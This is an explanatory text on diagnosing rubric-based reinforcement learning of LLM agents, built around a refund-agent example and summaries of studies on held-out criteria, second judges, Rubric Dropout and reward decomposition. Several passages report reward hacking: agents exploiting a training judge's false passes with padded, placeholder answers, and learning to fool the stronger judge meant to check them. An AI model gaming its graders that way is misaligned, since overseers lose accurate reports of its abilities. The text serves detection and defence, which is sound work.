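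The experiments measure little of this. Hübotter and colleagues report accuracy, Song and colleagues report accuracy or one writing score, and the rubric studies mainly report total scores. An average across tests can also hide a loss on one of them. In Zheng and colleagues' study, text feedback alone raised Qwen3-4B's score on one medical test from 48.6 to 56.1 but lowered it on another, HealthBench, from 33.8 to 29.2. Xia and colleagues come closest to measuring conflict between criteria. Correcting the advantages of suppressed criteria reduced the share of medical test prompts with any suppressed criteria only from 25.1% to 22.7%.

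A direct test would train the same agent three times, once with separate scores, once with one comment per attribute, and once with both, then compare the results on each attribute. Until someone runs this test, the refund developer has better reasons to use text to help the agent fix mistakes than to tell it which attributes matter most. The developer could sensibly start with error messages from the shop's software, because they are specific and usually true. The rule that a short letter can't make up for a wrong decision should stay in the reward, where the developer can set it and check it.

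## Checking from the separate scores what the agent has learned

The separate scores from a training run can show that one skill declined while the total rose. With some extra checks, they can also show that a score rose without any improvement in the skill it is meant to measure.

### A procedure for judging a training run

A developer can judge a run with six checks:

1. Log every attribute of every attempt before any rescaling or adding, along with the attempt's length and number of tool calls. Plot each kind of task separately.
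2. Track how the attributes vary together among attempts at the same task.
3. Keep some criteria out of the reward for the whole run, and score a sample of attempts on them at regular intervals.
4. Have a second judge, ideally from a different company, mark the same sample against the training rubric.
5. Compare the trained agent with the untrained one on the same tasks. Ask people or a strong judge which whole attempt is better, without showing them the rubric.
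6. Rank the saved versions of the agent again under other combining rules.

Two of these checks have exposed failures that did not show up in the training scores. In the ProRubric study, held-out criteria showed that appropriateness fell as coverage rose. Judging without a rubric revealed the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Differences in task difficulty can hide a conflict between attributes when their scores are correlated across tasks. Suppose the refund agent makes two attempts at an easy case, scoring (0.9, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.9) for deciding and brevity, and two at a hard case, scoring (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). Across all four attempts, the correlation is +0.8, because both scores are higher on the easy case. Within each case, it is −1, because the better decision comes with the longer letter. The correlation within tasks matters more here, because GRPO compares attempts at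 the same task. A negative value is a warning sign of interference, as the covariance law suggests.

*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026), a paper on models for images and text, gives another reason to track these relationships. It derives an upper limit on how much of the combined objective a developer can lose by training on each component separately. The limit rises with the size of the covariances between components, whether positive or negative. A large covariance leaves room for a loss but doesn't prove that one will occur.

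A correlation near +1 between two scores can mean that the skills depend on each other, or that the judge gives high scores on every quality to attempts it rates highly overall. To find out which, the developer can edit an attempt so that only one quality changes, then check which scores change.

The table lists some common patterns. Each can have more than one cause, so the last column gives a way to investigate.

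| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Total rises, one attribute falls | Another attribute is displacing it, or training is unstable | Train on the falling attribute alone |
| Training attributes rise, held-out criteria fall | The rubric leaves out something important | Compare whole attempts without the rubric |
| Training judge's scores rise, second judge's fall | The agent is exploiting the training judge's errors | Read the criteria that only the training judge credits |
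| All attributes rise and fall together | One skill supports the rest, or the judge's overall impression affects every mark | Edit one quality and score the attempt again |
| Step scores and step counts rise, completed tasks do not | Extra steps earn credit without helping | Let the agent finish from different steps and compare results |
| One attribute never improves | The agent almost never succeeds at it, or a gate removes the signal | Count the groups in which every attempt scores the same |
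| An attribute's average is high, but the same cases keep failing | The average mixes cases that need opposite actions | Split the score by the correct action |
| The best model changes with the combining rule | The models make different trade-offs | Ask users which trade-off they prefer |

### A weakness that the total hides

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of an average that mixes opposite actions. The study evaluated 13 finished models without training any, so it can't show whether a combined training reward caused the weakness.

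The benchmark has 97 tasks in which the agent acts as an analyst on industrial quality projects. In one case, inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye. Before analysing the reject rate, the agent has to check whether the inspectors' verdicts are reliable. If they aren't, the later analyses are invalid and the agent should stop. Many of the decisions come in matched versions, with the same point in the project but different data. The agent should continue in one version and stop or take a different route in the other, so an agent that always continues or always stops can't do well on both.

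On average, the models chose correctly on 92% of the matched decisions to continue and on 19% of those to stop or change route. Lack of information explains only some of the errors. In 272 of the decisions to stop or change route, the agent had reported the relevant test results correctly, but it took the wrong route in 201 of them.

The total reward for a task is

reward = H(recall, precision, numerical accuracy, routing accuracy) × (1 − misuse) × integrity

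H is the harmonic mean. Recall measures whether the agent ran the required analyses, precision measures whether it avoided others, and routing accuracy measures how many of its decisions were right. Misuse ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises violated statistical assumptions. Integrity is 0 if the agent used data that the environment had withheld, and 1 otherwise.

In one circuit-board task, GPT-6 Astra measured the inspectors' agreement at 0.55, below the required 0.60. It wrote that the inspections were unreliable, then analysed the reject rate anyway. It scored 1 for recall, ⅓ for precision, 1 for numerical accuracy and ½ for routing, and neither penalty applied. Its reward was

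4 ÷ (1 + 3 + 1 + 2) ≈ 0.57

So even a harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more than an ordinary average does, gave more than half the maximum to an agent that continued after it should have stopped.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average reward of the 13 models, 0.662, but chose correctly in only 23% of the cases where it should have stopped or changed route. A separate score for routing accuracy would not have been enough to reveal this, because a full pass through the benchmark contains 248 decisions to continue and 52 to stop or change route. An agent that always continued would be right 83% of the time. The developer has to score routing accuracy separately for each correct action. For the refund agent, this means testing pairs of cases that differ in one fact, such as a return made on the last permitted day and one made a day late.

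#### Rankings under other rules

Peng and colleagues recomputed the ranking under 11 other combinations of the same scores. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order did not change:

| Combination | Rank correlation | Top three kept | Largest move (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.98 | 3 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 1.00 | 3 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 3 | 2 |
| Routing counted twice | 0.99 | 3 | 1 |
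| Six changes to the penalties | 0.99–1.00 | 3 | 0–1 |
| Routing only | 0.90 | 2 | 3 |

The same model came first under every rule tested, which is good evidence that the choice of rule hardly affects which model is best on this benchmark. But the best model isn't necessarily good at every skill, because a ranking can't show a weakness that every model shares. All 13 models were right on between 10% and 25% of the decisions to stop or change route.

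A developer who watches only the total reward can miss that an agent has become better at one kind of decision and worse at another. When Peng and colleagues told the models that a justified stop counts as finishing the task, GPT-6 Astra's average reward rose only from 0.662 to 0.717. Its accuracy on decisions to stop or change route rose from 23% to 79%, while its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%.

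The size of the weakness depends on what counts as an error. The automated scorer counts a forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent's report doesn't rely on it. Quality-improvement experts instead judged the conclusions in a sample of reports from 11 of the models. On this sample, the experts accepted 50% of the decisions to stop or change route and 75% of the decisions to continue, while the scorer accepted 17% and 90%. The gap between the two kinds of decision was therefore 25 percentage points by the experts' judgement and 73 by the automated scores. The weakness is real, but it looks much smaller to someone who reads only the final report.

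### A second judge during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps during training, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the models' answers to separate test questions with different rubrics. The researchers used the stronger judge only for these checks because it costs 20 times as much per token.

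In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600. At that point, the training judge passed 89.5% of the science criteria and the stronger judge only 46.0%. The training judge's errors were almost all false passes, since it rejected just 0.1% of criteria that the stronger judge accepted.

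The direction of the two curves is better evidence than the gap between them. A judge that always scored 20 points higher would create a large gap, but it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. The curves could still diverge if the stronger judge's own errors changed with the agent's style, so Yang and colleagues also read the answers. They found that late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

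#### Testing a judge by deleting content

A developer can also test the training judge directly. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 medical answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion but leave the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the rubric required the agent to ask where the patient lived, but the judge gave credit to an answer that merely noted that guidelines differ between regions.

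Some deletions may have been incomplete, so these figures could overstate the problem. But the test needs no further training, and it shows which criteria the judge marks as met without evidence. For the refund agent, the developer could delete the reason for the decision from 100 letters and count how many the judge still passes on "gives the reason".

#### Dropping random criteria at each step

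Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent the decline. At each training step, their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of each rubric's criteria and computes the reward from the rest:

reward = Σ mₖwₖsₖ ÷ Σ mₖwₖ

sₖ is the mark for criterion k, wₖ is its weight, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. All attempts in a group use the same subset of criteria, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores based on different criteria.

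Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent can't rely on a trick that satisfies one criterion if that criterion often disappears, though they offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation. Suppose one attempt beats its group's average by 0.8 on a single criterion, and another beats it by 0.2 on each of four criteria. With equal weights of 1, both lead by 0.8 in total. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of disappearing, both leads average 0.4 before GRPO rescales them. But the first lead has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the second only 0.2, so the attempt that depends on one criterion gets a less consistent signal.

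The table gives the stronger judge's scores. The "late" columns are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Model and subject | Ordinary training, peak | Ordinary, late | 30% dropped, late | 50% dropped, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
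| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria usually slowed the decline, but in every row the peak of ordinary training was higher than any of the late scores. A developer who can use a second judge may therefore gain more by stopping near the peak than by continuing to train with dropped criteria. The peak is the best of about 30 measurements, so it is partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a ten-point lead in science. Dropping criteria needs no extra judge calls, so it is a sensible precaution when the developer can't check often.

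The medical gains are much less certain than the scientific ones. Most results come from single runs, but the 4-billion-parameter medical model had two runs with 50% of criteria dropped. One scored 26.2, 3 points above the 23.2 from ordinary training, and the other scored 23.1, which is no gain.

Many rubrics contain near-duplicates, which weaken the method. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested dropping similar criteria as a block. This raised the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six settings, but the largest gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs. In the earlier pair, dropping blocks scored 1.1 points lower than dropping single criteria.

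POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that distinguish between attempts, did slightly better than a plain weighted sum in Yazdani and colleagues' tests on the rubrics themselves. Yang and colleagues tested a simplified version with the stronger judge and different medical rubrics, and it scored 27.0, below the 28.2 from ordinary training. They suggest that POW3R puts the most pressure on the criteria that the agent is learning to exploit. Because they simplified the method, their result is a warning about the approach but not a fair test of the original.

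Randomly dropping criteria during training doesn't replace held-out criteria. A criterion dropped at one step can return at the next, so the agent still trains on all of them.

### Finding which reward drives a decision

Curves of the separate scores show what an agent achieved, but not which reward led it to choose a particular action. Before language-model agents became common, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a tool for this at Sony AI. Their method, SAC-D, adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm often used for simulated robots. SAC's critic predicts how much future reward will follow from an action. SAC-D's critic makes one prediction for each component of the reward:

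Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the critic predicts after action a in situation s, and Qᵢ is the part from component i. The parts add up exactly to Q(s, a) because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

The influence of a component measures how much it pulls on the action. For actions described by continuous numbers, such as the thrust of an engine, it is

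influence of i = λ × ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

where ∇ₐQ is the change in the action that would raise the predicted reward fastest, Q₋ᵢ is the prediction without component i, and λ is a step size. The two gradients differ only by component i's own gradient, so the influence equals λ × |wᵢ| × ‖∇ₐQᵢ‖. A component therefore has influence only if its predicted reward depends on the action. Suppose a spacecraft expects 90 points for landing and −5 for fuel. If a small change in thrust alters the first prediction by 0.2 and the second by 0.6, fuel has 75% of the influence even though landing is worth far more.

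#### Three demonstrations

In a simulation of a two-legged robot crossing obstacles, the agent often stood still early in training. The penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the critic predicted almost no forward progress. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1. Over ten trials, the robots made much more progress in early training than with a constant weight.

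In a lunar-landing simulation, the separate predictions revealed a fault in the agent's inputs. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward. Nothing the agent observed changed during the wait, so the critic couldn't predict how soon the reward would come. Adding the time since the spacecraft stopped moving to the inputs made the prediction much more accurate.

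The critic also sometimes predicted a positive reward for crashing, although that component can only be zero or negative. Forcing the prediction to stay at or below zero made it easier to interpret but didn't improve the agent's behaviour.

These are illustrations on simple, well-studied tasks, and SAC-D eventually learned both tasks without the changes. A plain version of the method did worse than ordinary SAC and needed two further adjustments to match it. The predictions apply only to the current policy, so a developer can calculate how that policy would score under new weights, but not how the agent would behave after training on those weights.

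#### Later uses

*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses the same decomposition to switch off or reweight parts of the reward after training, but in agents that choose actions directly from predicted values. The influence metric doesn't seem to have been used on language-model agents. GRPO has no critic whose predictions could be split, and the gradient in the formula doesn't exist for a language model's actions, because tokens are discrete. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest comparing action probabilities in such cases but didn't test this.

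Two recent, related methods for language-model agents use separate quantities to train the agent, not to explain its choices. In *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), the critic predicts both future reward and the chance of completing the task, and changes in the second prediction determine the credit for each step. Terzolo and Sinha (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, calculate a separate advantage for each part of a task without learning any value predictions.

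A developer without a critic can get the same information by having the agent finish the task many times from each of two choices. Suppose the refund agent can open the payment record or decide at once. Opening the record raises the share of correct decisions from 60% to 80% but lowers the average efficiency score from 0.9 to 0.6. With equal weights, the loss of 0.3 is larger than the gain of 0.2, so skipping the record earns a higher total reward. The two differences show that this happens because of the weight on efficiency.

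### A diagnostic matrix in a working service

The Chinese company Meituan uses separate scores to decide what to change in Xiaotuan, an assistant with over a million daily users that recommends restaurants, shops and other local services. *ATLAS* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a matrix of scores with three rows for the stages of an attempt (thinking, using tools and responding) and five columns for relevance, factual accuracy, timeliness, reliability, and intent and planning. Other scores measure whether the assistant follows rules and remembers corrections from earlier in the conversation.

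Separate scores help developers find where an error began. In one example, the agent recommended the wrong kind of food. A score for the response alone would have flagged the recommendation as irrelevant, but the response accurately summarised the search results. The error began when the agent misunderstood the request and replaced the food category in its search query. Training the agent to write better responses would not have fixed the error.

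Language models produce 41 of the scores. For each one, Meituan collects about 1,000 labelled examples from recent use, refines the judging model's instructions on half of them, and tests the model on the other half. It measures performance by F1, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge. Judges given the full instructions averaged 0.954, compared with 0.800 for those given only a bare description of the task. The full instructions raised F1 from 0.378 to 0.938 for judging whether the assistant had acted on a user's correction. Three language models labelled the long attempts, and Meituan kept only the cases on which all three agreed, with spot checks by people. Leaving out the cases on which the models disagreed makes the test easier than judging ordinary cases.

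The developers use the matrix to choose between fixing the surrounding software, adding training examples and running reinforcement learning. For the version in the paper, they also turned some of the scores into a GRPO reward:

reward = compliance gate × Σ wₘsₘ

The gate is 0 if the attempt breaks any compliance rule. The reward left out all nine scores for intent and planning, so these could have served as held-out criteria. But the paper reports pre-release results only as group averages, and the two groups that contain these nine scores, thinking and tool use, also contain scores that the reward included.

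The better evidence comes from people who did not use the matrix. In a blind comparison on 1,000 requests, reviewers found relevant recommendations 6.2 percentage points more often with the new agent than with the old one, and found invented key facts 6.9 points less often. In a 14-day trial with nearly two million users in each group, the new agent's users placed 6.13% more paid orders. They also spent 4.51% more, but this difference could be due to chance.

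Both agents used the same underlying model and tools, so the new training probably caused the improvement. But Meituan didn't compare it with training on a single overall score, so these results can't show how much the matrix itself contributed.

### When a check stops being independent

One judge's errors can affect all ten of its scores, so the scores are not independent checks. If the judge overrates long letters, its scores for clarity, completeness and accuracy may all rise as the refund agent's letters get longer. A second judge helps only if it makes different errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable scoring, reports that the accuracy of 18 judges on difficult rubric items ranged from 56% to 85%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The review also describes agents that trained against judges capable of step-by-step reasoning and learned to fool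 the stronger judge meant to check them.

Researchers can study this problem by giving a judge a known fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method to observe how agents come to exploit the fault, and adds an automated detector for signs of exploitation in their attempts. A developer can run a similar test on a small scale by adding irrelevant paragraphs to good letters and checking whether both judges' scores rise. If both rise, the judges' agreement can't rule out that a letter scored well because of its length.

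A held-out criterion no longer gives an independent, unbiased result once the developer uses it to adjust weights, revise the rubric or choose which saved model to keep. Suppose 30 saved models are equally good, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The model with the highest score will look about two points better than it is. The same problem arises when the developer uses a second judge's scores to decide when to stop training.

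For this reason, the refund developer can keep two sets of test cases. The developer uses one set, scored by a second judge, to choose the weights and the saved model. Experienced staff mark the other set only for the final comparison with the untrained agent. If their marks lead to another round of training, the next final comparison needs new cases.
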